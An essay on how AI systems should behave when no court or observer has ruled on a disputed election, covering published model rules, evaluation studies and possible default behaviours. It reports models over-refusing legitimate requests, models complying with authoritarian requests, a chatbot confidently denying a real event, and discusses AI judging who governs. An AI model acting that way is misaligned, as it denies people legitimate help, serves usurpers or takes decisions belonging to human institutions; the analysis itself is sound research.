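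Debre and Morgenbesser call such behaviour "mock compliance". They studied elections in Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt in which the rulers favoured "shadow" observer groups over professional ones. In the ranking they cite, the Cambodian and Zimbabwean elections were the fifth and sixth worst of 73 held that year. Morgenbesser's *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms* lists 11 countries where shadow groups have worked, including Rwanda, Azerbaijan and Venezuela. The political scientists Bush, Cottiero and Prather call them "zombie" monitors and found, as cited by Özkaraca and Pratt, that by 2020 they covered about as many elections as high-quality monitors did.

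Daxecker and Schneider argue in *Who Invites Whom?* that leaders invite a mixture of lenient and critical missions because disagreement among them improves the chance of a favourable assessment. The Austrian observer's article reports that in the 2000s a post-communist head of state met four observer groups after an election, and only the OSCE's representative described serious failings. When the television cameras came in, the head of state announced that all the groups but one were quite satisfied.

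Özkaraca and Pratt tested whether this persuades anyone. They gave about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials a hypothetical Kenyan election that observers had criticised. In some versions the government attacked the observers' credibility, and in others it cited praise from a zombie monitor. Neither reply improved the Kenyans' overall view of the election. Both partly restored the American officials' confidence in it, and citing the zombie monitor did so without provoking a backlash in the policies they recommended. The officials lacked first-hand knowledge of the country, and an AI system that knows it only from documents may be just as easy to confuse.

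Lenient monitors can also make an invitation almost useless as evidence of legitimacy. With the original invented figures, half of illegitimate presidents and 98% of legitimate ones admit observers, so an invitation lowers the probability that a president is illegitimate from 30% to about 18%. If most of the illegitimate presidents who used to refuse invite friendly observers instead, so that 90% of all illegitimate presidents admit somebody, an invitation lowers the probability only to about 28%.

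### A rigged vote and a broken commitment

People often use a refusal as evidence for two different claims. When the United States did not invite the OSCE to observe its 2026 midterms, Cohen (2026), in *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades* for the American news site Democracy Docket, presented the decision as adding to concerns that the administration wanted to undermine the vote. ODIHR complained only that the United States had broken its commitment and would lose an independent analysis of changes to election law since the last federal vote. It did not say that anyone was rigging the election.

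A government's refusal to invite observers is close to conclusive evidence that it broke a commitment to invite them, because the refusal is itself the breach. Concluding that the election was stolen requires several further inferences, each of which could be wrong. The government may have refused for a reason other than fraud. Even if it was willing to cheat, it may not have needed to, since the leaders Hyde calls pseudo-democrats run clean elections when they are confident of winning. And if it did cheat, the cheating may not have changed the result.

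In the American case, the federal administration refused the observers, but state and local officials ran the voting and counted the ballots. The opposition Democrats then won the midterms, which is hard to reconcile with a successful plan to rig them for the president's party, though it does not prove that every contest was fair. Russia's refusal of observers in 2024 was likewise evidence of a broken commitment, while the evidence of fraud came from other sources.

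An AI system can therefore state as fact that the government broke its commitment, while treating fraud as a matter of probability. It should not treat this breach as proof that the government is illegitimate, because a president who won honestly and then broke a promise to the OSCE is still the president.

When established democracies refuse observers, they may also weaken the argument from silence for everyone else, because it works only while honest governments nearly always invite observers. Hyde expected the practice of inviting them to weaken if powerful states stopped valuing democracy abroad, and expected pseudo-democrats to stop first. If honest governments stop as well, outsiders will find it harder to tell them from pseudo-democrats.

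### Silence in a government's favour

Silence can count in a government's favour if the arbiter would probably have spoken had something been wrong. Suppose that the losing candidate in an election is free to sue, has agents in most polling stations and lives in a country whose court has annulled a presidential election before. Nobody files a petition by the deadline, so the court never rules. To use two more invented figures, if no petition is filed after 80% of honest elections and 20% of stolen ones, the likelihood ratio is a quarter, and the 30% probability that the election was stolen falls to about 10%.

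An arbiter's decision to stay away can also be a sign of trust. Hyde stopped expecting Chile to invite observers after 1992, and the Czech Republic after 2003, because observer groups had publicly told such countries that their elections no longer needed monitoring. Most of the evidence comes from the reason the observers gave. If they had stayed away without explanation, an outsider could not have told whether they trusted the elections or lacked funds.

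Some arbiters are so reluctant to criticise that their silence does not support a government's claim to legitimacy. No African regional observer mission condemned the incumbents after elections in Chad and Benin. *Not Free or Credible*, published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, argues that this is because the leaders of the member states value stability for political elites above democracy. They tend to condemn only rulers who destabilise neighbouring countries or rig elections incompetently. The missions would probably issue the same polite statement whether an incumbent had cheated skilfully or had not cheated at all. The lack of a petition against the result would not support the winner's claim either if the losing candidate was in prison when the filing deadline passed.

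## Published rules for AI systems and how current models behave

An AI system that has estimated the probability that a president lost still needs a rule for acting on that estimate. If the estimate is 39%, somebody must have decided beforehand whether that is high enough to refuse a request from one of the president's officials. The companies that train the models can decide this, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave.

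### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. A model should follow an instruction unless it conflicts with a higher one. In the opening example, the interior ministry official is the user, so the model should write the dismissal letters unless a higher rule forbids it.

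The most relevant prohibition is one of the "red lines" that OpenAI promises to uphold wherever people use its models, which bars using them for "eroding participation in civic processes". Replacing the governors to keep a defeated president in office would arguably do that, because the votes would no longer decide who governs, but replacing them on the orders of a president who won would not. So whether the red line applies depends on who won, and it doesn't specify whom the model should believe about that.

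The rule on obeying the law has the same gap. At system level, a model should operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and user are. The law of the official's country presumably lets the lawful president dismiss governors, but the parties disagree about who that is.

The rule that a model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict does not apply to the official's request, though it appears to. The request involves only one such principle, a prohibition, and because no authority has ruled, the model lacks the fact it needs to tell whether that prohibition applies.

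OpenAI's guidance on ambiguous requests makes refusal less likely. If some reasonable interpretations of a request fit the rules and others don't, the model should assume the best intentions and not judge the user. It should refuse only if the chain of command requires it. On one reasonable interpretation, the official is doing ordinary staff work for an elected president, so the October 2025 text, taken literally, points towards writing the letters.

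I would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI wanted this result.

 

Its example for this guidance is a user who types "legal insider trading". Misjudging one person's motives does little damage, but misjudging an interior ministry could help end an elected government.

Other parts of the document call for caution. When a model acts in the world and the user's goals are unclear, it should limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. It should prefer steps that are easy to undo and that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible, and back things up before doing anything it cannot undo. A model following this advice might draft the letters and leave the official to send them. But the advice is mainly meant to prevent misunderstandings between the model and its user. If the official confirms that the governors should go, that clears up any misunderstanding, but it doesn't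 show that the president won.

Some of OpenAI's rules apply even when no authority has ruled on who holds power legitimately, because they don't depend on who holds it. A model must not help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. If the official asked for messages that played on the fears of young voters in one province to make them accept the result, the model should refuse even if the president won by a landslide. The model also must not take it upon itself to enforce laws or morality, so it must not report the ministry to a newspaper on its own initiative.

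OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new principles for teenage users, added in December 2025, and an August 2026 clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification matters when an official claims that no court has ruled.

A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

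Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The official could therefore tell the model to stop preferring reversible steps. The move may matter little in practice, since Mowshowitz reports that the AI model Opus identified no functional change, given what users could already do.

OpenAI now asks models to use judgment mostly about what the user wants. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose", which would seem to cover choosing a country's president. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asks models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and to attend to the circumstances of the people affected, who here include the governors and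 the voters. A model has more reason to hesitate under this version, but it still has to find out who won.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more openly on the model's own assessment. It asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. When no authority has ruled, the fairness of the process is often what is disputed. The other two considerations are easier to apply because, even without knowing how anyone voted, a model can often see that a decree is secret or that it forbids the governors to appeal.

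### Proposed rules on coups and illegal acts

Researchers outside these companies have proposed stricter rules. Forethought recommends that developers forbid their systems from helping with coups, in documents like the Model Spec and in the terms of government contracts. It says systems should follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to help anyone bypass security or give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden allegiance to one person or group. It also recommends that governments adopt rules that keep their AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

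The limit on military systems would work well while no authority has ruled on who won, because an inspector can count how many systems answer to the president without knowing whether he won. The rule against partisan service would help a little with the official's list of successors. If he asked the model to choose people for their loyalty to the president's party, the model could object to that criterion whoever won, though many countries let presidents appoint their allies. To follow a general duty to obey the law, the model would again need to know whose decrees are law.

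Forethought also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no one company's hidden loyalties can capture the state. But in the opening example, if one model declines to write the letters, the official can ask another, and the most compliant supplier then sets the standard for the whole ministry. The providers would also need a common rule for disputed elections.

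Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the duty to follow the law most fully in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for only within the law, and would refuse illegal orders. They think laws no longer need to be translated into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined doing for a few laws, because current models can read and reason about laws as people write them.

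That ability helps most where the text is clear and the facts are known, as they were when Sri Lanka's president dissolved parliament too early in 2018. It would have helped far less in Peru, where the judges disagreed about whether Congress had refused its confidence.

To apply the duty to unsettled law, designers have to choose how likely an act must be to be illegal before an agent refuses to help. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the decree dismissing the governors is illegal. If it refuses only what is probably illegal, it will write the letters. If it helps only when an act is almost certainly legal, it will refuse, and it will also refuse much legitimate government work. In a disputed election, this threshold would matter more than the general commitment to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as a first step that leaves many important questions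 unanswered.

### What models refuse

A company's written rules show how it wants its models to behave, but the models don't always comply. In March 2026 the researcher Andrew Hall, who publishes under the name Free Systems, tested how models respond to authoritarian requests. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, he wrote 138 scenarios that drew on historical authoritarian methods. They included requests to build mass surveillance systems, spread strategic disinformation and hide a model's safety problems from inspectors.

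He sent them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer normally adds. Language models took turns scoring the answers from 1 to 5, and none graded its own. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

When Hall made the requests directly, Claude and GPT resisted all of them and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Models generally resisted less when he disguised the requests.

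Hall had not yet checked the automated scores behind these results against human raters, and all five companies have changed their models since March. He also set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. This makes the test easier to repeat but shows little about how often a model would give the same official a different answer on another day.

A bigger limitation for disputed elections is that most of the direct requests in Hall's test would be wrong whoever made them. GPT-5.4 refused to build a system that used facial recognition to identify protest organisers. Grok agreed to design a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". A model can object to either request without knowing who won an election. The official's dismissal letters, however, would be routine if the president had won, so a model could resist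 every direct request in the test and still write them.

Hall recognises a version of this problem. A request to help "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe ordinary administration or repression, depending on context the model lacks. He gives the argument that models should resist such requests because they will do more and more work on people's behalf, and the opposing argument that private companies should not dictate to an elected government. He thinks models first need to be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that democratic, regulatory and contractual arrangements should then settle when they act on it. In a disputed election, though, the parties disagree about the democratic arrangements themselves.

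Anthropic later adopted the test. Free Systems reports that the company uses it, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", both to train and to evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it. The improvement is evidence that training can change this behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model would handle an unfamiliar case well, because it may have practised on similar scenarios. For this reason, Hall has called for new scenarios that stay secret until the evaluation.

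A high refusal rate can also come from a habit of refusing. Pattison and colleagues (April 2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules the researchers considered indefensible, and the models refused 75.4% of the time. Models that were judging whether each rule deserved obedience should have helped far more often.

One of the governors in the opening example might also ask a model how to stay in his post despite the decree. He would be asking for help getting around a rule, while the official is asking for help carrying one out. A model with the habit that Pattison and colleagues found might refuse the governor and help the official without considering who won. Nobody seems to have tested this pair of requests, so this is only a guess.

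A July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found another pattern that could favour incumbents. Models refused 34% of requests to criticise restrictive governments, against 14% for permissive ones. People under governments that punish criticism have the fewest places to publish it, and they would also get the least help from the models. The cause is not clear from the gap alone. Models may have learned the pattern from the text available about each country, or companies may be avoiding legal trouble in the restrictive ones.

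The studies found different overall refusal rates. Two of the five models Hall tested resisted every direct request, a rate far above any model's average in *PowerBench*. The models and scoring differed, but the requests probably explain much of the gap, since Hall's direct requests made the authoritarian purpose plain. Neither result shows how models would handle a ministry's routine paperwork during a disputed election.

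### Rulings that a model misses

A model that would obey a ruling can still go wrong if it has no information about it. On 3 January 2026, the day American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT denied that it had happened, while Claude and Gemini searched the web and described it correctly.

ChatGPT's flat denial was worse than admitting that its information was old, which would have given the user a reason to check. If an official in Caracas had asked that morning for a document in Maduro's name, a model that made this mistake would have had no reason to hesitate. Such a model could also deny that a court had issued a judgment when someone asked about it on the day the court announced it.

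Web search has made this less common but hasn't ended it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterms. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

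Those answers concerned deadlines and procedures, which election offices publish well in advance. A new ruling may be harder to find. It may be published only in the country's language, on a court website the government can take offline, and most of the older articles about the dispute will still describe the case as undecided. A model that counts articles instead of checking their dates will conclude that there is no ruling.

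The official may also tell the model that no court judgment exists. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a user's attached files and the pages a model finds online have no authority to instruct it, but it can still use them as information. It could therefore treat a judgment on the court's website as evidence against the official's claim. But it would have to search for the judgment first, and a request for twelve dismissal letters gives it no obvious reason to do so.

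### A test that varies the ruling

None of these experiments varies whether an arbiter has ruled. Hall varied how openly he made a request, *PowerBench* varied who would gain or lose power, Pattison and colleagues studied bad rules, and the Oversight Board compared governments. WIRED and the nonprofit checked whether chatbots knew current facts. Their results don't show whether a model treats the lack of a ruling as permission, as a reason to refuse or as irrelevant.

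A direct test would keep the request fixed and change only what the arbiter had done. It could use invented countries, so that the models could not draw on what they had read about real ones. Every version would describe the same disputed election and name the same arbiters. The researchers would then vary three things:

- *The ruling.* The arbiter has ruled for the requester's side or against it, or is silent because of exclusion, deadlock, delay or abstention. This makes six versions.
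- *The requester.* The request comes from the sitting president's staff or from the challenger's.
- *The task.* The requester wants to pay salaries, appoint temporary governors or dismiss the governors permanently.

These choices produce 36 combinations. With 20 invented countries and five attempts at each prompt, each model would give 3,600 answers, or 100 per combination. The repeated attempts would show whether a model's behaviour was stable. Human raters should check a sample of the scores, and the scale should include partial help, such as drafting the letters but advising the official to wait for the court.

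The most useful result would be where a model's behaviour during silence falls between its behaviour after the two kinds of ruling. One way to calculate it is

position = (refusals in silence − refusals after a favourable ruling) ÷ (refusals after an unfavourable ruling − refusals after a favourable ruling).

Suppose a model refuses the president's staff 10% of the time after a ruling for him, 70% after a ruling against him and 25% when there is no ruling. Its position is (25 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 0.25. A position of 0 would mean that the model treated the lack of a ruling like a favourable ruling, and 1 like an unfavourable one. If the refusal rate were nearly the same after both rulings, the calculation would be meaningless, but the researchers would learn that the model ignores arbiters.

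Comparing the two requesters would then expose any bias. If the position were 0.25 for the president's staff and 0.75 for the challenger's, the model would be favouring the incumbent whenever the arbiters were silent. Comparing the kinds of silence would show whether the model interpreted them sensibly. Its refusals of the president's staff should rise more when he has kept observers out than when a busy court has not reached the case.

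A second part of the test could cover cases where a court has ruled but appears not to have. The researchers would place an unfavourable ruling in a searchable news archive and have the official claim that no court had decided. They could then distinguish between models that never searched, models that searched but missed the ruling, and models that found it and wrote the letters anyway. In another version, the ruling would arrive after the model had finished five of the twelve letters, and the researchers would check whether it stopped before the sixth.

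## Default behaviours an AI system could adopt

A test like that could show how a model behaves when no arbiter has ruled, but its designers would still have to decide how it ought to behave. They have at least six defaults to choose from:

- *Carry on*: do the work as if nobody disputed the requester's authority.
- *Refuse*: decline every request connected with the disputed power, whichever side makes it.
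- *Preserve*: help with work that keeps things as they were before the dispute, and decline work that would change them.
- *Substitute*: go down a fixed list of other bodies and follow the first one that has made a finding.
- *Judge*: work out from the evidence who probably holds power legitimately, and act on the answer.
- *Report*: state that no one has ruled, set out the evidence and leave the decision to people.

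Courts and ministries have already faced most of these choices, because they too sometimes have to act before anyone has settled who holds power legitimately.

### Carry on

Courts in many countries assume that officials have acted properly until someone produces good evidence that they have not. American lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. In 1926 the US Supreme Court relied on it to uphold the government's sale of seized German patents to a private foundation, even though the official in charge of the seized property also headed the foundation. An AI system that carried on would make the same assumption about the interior ministry official. It would write the dismissal letters, and anyone who objected would have to show that the president had no right to sign the decree.

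But the presumption concerns how an official used his office, and in a disputed election people disagree about whether he holds it. The de facto officer doctrine of common-law countries is a closer match. If someone occupies a public office and appears to hold it lawfully, his acts bind the public even if a court later finds that he had no right to the post. The doctrine protects people who relied on him in good faith, such as a couple whose marriage registrar was not validly appointed. It does not oblige anyone to help an official whose right to the office they have reason to doubt.

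International law similarly tends to deal with whoever has effective control of a country. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and held it for two and a half years. The government that followed annulled contracts he had made, and Britain, which had never recognised him, brought claims for two of its companies. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated the case in 1923. He accepted that Tinoco's regime had been the government because it had controlled the country, however it had come to power. Even so, he rejected a bank's claim for money it had paid to Tinoco, because the bank knew that Tinoco meant to live on it after fleeing abroad.

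Tacit consent is a weaker argument for carrying on than it seems. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted a map placing the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, because Thai authorities received the map in 1908 and did not object for many years. The court cited an old maxim that silence counts as consent if the silent party should have spoken and could have. Observers kept out of the country by its government could not have spoken about the vote, and a court that nobody has asked to rule has no duty to speak, so an official cannot fairly treat their silence as agreement.

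The practical case for carrying on is much better. Very little of what a government does depends on who won the last election, and people need hospitals, salaries and clean water throughout a dispute. But a defeated president who stays in the palace still controls the ministries, so a system that carried on would work for him every time. Taft's award suggests that the system could carry on with the state's ordinary business and refuse whatever mainly serves the ruler himself. This is a good reply, but it makes the rule less simple, because somebody has to decide which business is ordinary. Dismissing a governor, for example, is routine in some countries and almost unheard of in others.

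### Refuse

For most of the twentieth century, French law treated an application as refused if a public authority left it unanswered. A law of 1900 set the waiting period at four months, and later legislation shortened it to two. The rule was meant to help applicants, who could not go to court without a decision to challenge. In 2013 France reversed the general rule, and silence now normally means approval. It kept many exceptions, including most requests for money and cases in which automatic approval could endanger public order or basic freedoms.

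An AI system that refused everything connected with the disputed power would restore a check that governments may soon lose, the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes how Soviet coup plotters in 1991 ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that some military commanders also refused orders during South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis, and warns that nobody may be left to refuse once AI systems have replaced officials and soldiers. A blanket refusal applies to both sides, so the system also doesn't have to decide who won.

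The commanders, however, refused particular orders but kept feeding their troops. An AI system that declined every request would hurt people who have no part in the dispute. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in 1971, when it advised that South Africa's continued rule over Namibia was illegal and that other states must not recognise its official acts there. The Court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those would only harm the people of Namibia.

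Designers could make a similar exception by having the system refuse only what depends on the disputed authority. It would keep processing a pension that parliament granted years ago but not a bonus that the president announced last week. This answers most of the objection, although "connected" can still be read broadly. The head of the pension agency may owe her job to a minister who owes his to the president, so someone has to decide how indirect a connection can be and still count.

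Refusing both sides can also affect them unequally. Refusal mostly hurts the president if his ministries run on AI and his opponent's campaign runs on volunteers, but it may hardly slow him down if the ministries still have plenty of clerks. The possibility of appeal justified the French rule, but an official refused by an AI system normally has nowhere to appeal. Designers could provide a route by having the system name the person or body that could authorise the work.

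### Preserve

Sri Lanka's judges followed a version of this default in 2018, when they temporarily suspended the dissolution of parliament. Countries such as Australia apply a similar idea to whole governments. Under Australia's caretaker conventions, ministers continue routine administration but avoid major policy decisions, large contracts and significant appointments from the dissolution of the lower house until the election result is clear. By that standard, the payroll in the opening example would continue and the governors would keep their jobs.

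A system can follow this default without forming a view about who won. The default also binds both claimants equally and leaves less for a late court to undo.

Choosing the date when the protected position begins is difficult. Suppose the electoral office removed 40,000 names from the voter roll in January. The country voted on 1 March, the president signed the decree against the governors on 22 March, and his term ends on 31 March.

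| Starting date | Governors | The 40,000 names | The president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December, before the removals | Stay in their posts | Go back on the roll | Holds office until his term ends |
| 28 February, the day before the vote | Stay in their posts | Remain off the roll | Holds office until his term ends |
| 23 March, the day after the decree | Lose their posts | Remain off the roll | Holds office until his term ends |

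Preserving things as they were on the earliest date would require the system to change the roll. No choice of date settles what happens on 1 April, when "keeping things as they were" could mean leaving the president in the palace or respecting the end of his term.

American courts often try to preserve the last uncontested position, which suggests choosing a separate date for each matter. For the governors, that would be the day before the decree, and for the voter roll, the day before the removals. This is better than using one date for everything, but someone must still decide when each matter became contested, and an old grievance could push the date back by years.

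A system that preserves the existing position would still have to let payments change. Some people reach pension age during the dispute, and in many countries pensions rise with prices, so the system would have to preserve the rule that sets the pension rather than last month's list of payments. The European Union's budget rules offer a model. If a year starts without an agreed budget, the EU can spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, so that existing programmes continue and new ones wait.

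### Substitute

People who agree to arbitration often plan for a missing arbiter. Under the UN trade law commission's arbitration rules, if the parties cannot agree on who should appoint an arbitrator, either may ask the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to name an appointing authority. Neither can then block the case by refusing to agree. The OSCE's Moscow Mechanism works similarly for states that shut observers out.

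An AI system could have its own ordered list of bodies whose findings it would rely on. If the constitutional court had not ruled, the system would look for a finding by a UN official with a mandate to certify the election, then by the regional organisation, then by independent observers who had published their methods. Anyone could check whether the system had followed the list. The bodies on it have often collected evidence that no model can collect, such as the tally sheets from individual polling stations.

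However, the order of the list can decide the result, which gives whoever writes it some power over who governs. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, a system that put the Constitutional Council first would have worked for Gbagbo, and one that put the UN's certifier first would have worked for Ouattara.

At present that would probably be the company that trained the model, and foreign governments have little reason to accept this. *AI character is a big deal* imagines a government studying a rival country's AI model. The model's constitution includes principles about "supporting democratic institutions", but a company in the rival country wrote all of it. The government concludes that the model is a tool for projecting the rival's ideology. A list that ranked a Western observer group above a national court would raise the same suspicion, even if the ranking were sound.

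The company could instead train its systems to predict how some committee would interpret the list. Forethought considers this approach for ambiguous rules in general and finds it natural, since courts already interpret laws for everyone else. But if powerful AI systems deferred to the committee completely, its members could use them to stage a coup. Courts cannot do this today because people would stop obeying a court whose judgments became unreasonable enough. Training a system to predict what the committee would decide in good faith would reduce the danger, though a good-faith decision is harder to define.

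*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes a court inside each AI company. Users could flag a model's answers, and the model could flag cases where it was unclear how to apply its rules. AI would sort the flags, and five to seven full-time staff would choose which cases to hear. They would invite public comments and publish their reasons. The company would train later models on the opinions, and current models could look them up.

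Well before an election, such a court could usefully rule on what the list means, such as whether a regional body's press release counts as a finding. It would be badly suited to ruling on the election itself, because its judges would be company employees. Darmon and Reed defend using employees by arguing that the work takes technical knowledge and that outsiders cannot change a model, but they also suggest that outside experts, public officials or people elected by users might eventually sit on the court. The court might also be too slow. Meta's Oversight Board, which they criticise for slowness, decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and a disputed election may be over in a few weeks.

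The best answer to the objection is to agree on the order of the list with the competing parties before anyone knows who will win. The UN's certifier in Côte d'Ivoire had his mandate three years before the vote. A government that plans to cheat will probably not agree to a good list, although its refusal would then be public. Even on a good list, every body can be silent, so this default always needs another as a backup.

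### Judge

Article 4 of the French Civil Code forbids a judge to refuse a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. A judge who does so can be prosecuted for denying justice. An AI system that judged legitimacy for itself would likewise have a duty to reach an answer from whatever material it had.

The advantage is that the system would have an answer in a country with no constitutional court, on the night of a coup, and in the many local disputes that no international body will ever examine. Sometimes the answer would be easy, as it was in Sri Lanka in 2018. In other cases the evidence would be thin, and much of it would come from the two sides.

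One problem is that copies of the same model make the same errors. Suppose 10,000 officials must each decide whether to obey a usurper, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly. About 1,000 would obey, and hardly ever more than 1,100, so he would be short of staff. If copies of a single model with the same 10% chance of error filled all 10,000 posts, there would be a 10% chance that they would all obey him, and otherwise none would. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but only the second gives the usurper a real chance of running the whole state.

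Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects a related problem in law generally, where doctrine could become centralised and brittle as AI agents do more of the interpreting. Human officials' errors are not independent either, since many officials watch the same state television. A government could buy models from several companies, but this would help only to the extent that the models made different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may share some of them.

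The other problem is that nobody authorised the system to decide who governs. In November 2026, AI leaders publicly debated a much larger version of this objection. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

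Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected Axios's account of his views, but Axios stood by its reporting. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he opposed giving up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples of tasks, which were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

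The executives disagreed less about the principle than the headlines suggested, since none of them publicly defended rule by AI. But the principle is hard to apply to the interior ministry's request. Writing twelve letters is a small task, but a system that first decides whether the president won, and writes or withholds the letters accordingly, has taken a position on who governs. Neither Amodei's distinction nor a promise to keep humans in control settles how to classify the request, because the humans in this case disagree about which of them is in charge.

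The comparison with self-driving cars is also weak here. Investigators can count crashes per million miles, and nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Disputed elections are rare and differ from one another, and people may still disagree years later about who was right. So a company could hardly build the kind of safety record that makes the argument for self-driving cars persuasive.

Even a perfect record would not show that people had consented to an AI system's role. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks where the consent of most of humanity would enter a plan to let AI direct its future. The blogger Scott Alexander had written that he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity if "we" had determined that it was fully aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this. The objection about consent also applies on a smaller scale. Voters choose a president,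 and under most constitutions judges settle disputes about the choice. A model that settles such a dispute, even correctly, takes over a job that the constitution gave to someone else. Kolt notes that some theories ground the legitimacy of legal institutions in their human origins, and on those theories greater accuracy would not make the model's decision legitimate.

One reply to the objection is that every default affects who governs, and nobody authorised a system to carry on or to refuse, either. People also leave many smaller decisions to AI already, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism*, using his own coding session as an example. This reply shows that designers cannot avoid responsibility, but not that they should choose the default that needs the most authority. The other reply is that a country could grant the authority, for example through a law that let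 a particular system examine tally sheets and publish its arithmetic. That would meet much of the objection, and it would also make the system something like an arbiter, which people could criticise and appeal against.

A system may also end up judging because nobody gave it another rule. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will displace humans as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball urged listeners at a Harvard lecture to reject the idea, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed it. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which Ball adapted from the lecture, gives his own views,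 not necessarily OpenAI's. Whatever the industry believes, a model whose instructions do not mention disputed elections will still respond to the official somehow, depending on what it learned in training.

### Report

Roman judges could decline to decide a case. The writer Aulus Gellius, who judged private cases in Rome in the second century, once heard a man of excellent character claim money from a man with a terrible reputation. The claimant had no proof. Gellius could not make up his mind, so he swore that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*), and the authorities released him from the case.

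Modern courts very rarely say that they cannot determine what the law is. The best-known example is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges found that using such weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but said they could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote adopted the finding.

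An AI system that followed this example would tell the interior ministry official that no arbiter had ruled on the election, summarise the evidence on each side with its sources, and leave the decision to people. It could do this without claiming any authority it lacks. The response would be accurate whatever the reason for the lack of a ruling, and it would be as useful to a governor or a journalist as to the ministry.

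The nuclear weapons opinion answered a question, though. When two parties bring a dispute, a court can rarely stop at "it is not clear", because it has to decide who gets the money. Courts usually solve this with the burden of proof, under which the party who had to prove the point loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. An agent due to send a payment at nine o'clock has the same problem, because even if it summarises the dispute well, it still has to either send the payment on time or not.

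The agent could pass the decision to a human, but the nearest human is the official who made the request, and he will tell it to go ahead. Reporting to him would not change the outcome. For this default to have any effect, the designers must specify in advance who decides, and some of those people must be independent of the person making the request. Forethought suggests a version of this for autonomous weapons, in which several people would have to approve an order before it took effect and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. For the governors, that might mean approval from the ministry and from a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition. The agent would still need to follow one of the other defaults while it waits for their answer.

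### Three requests

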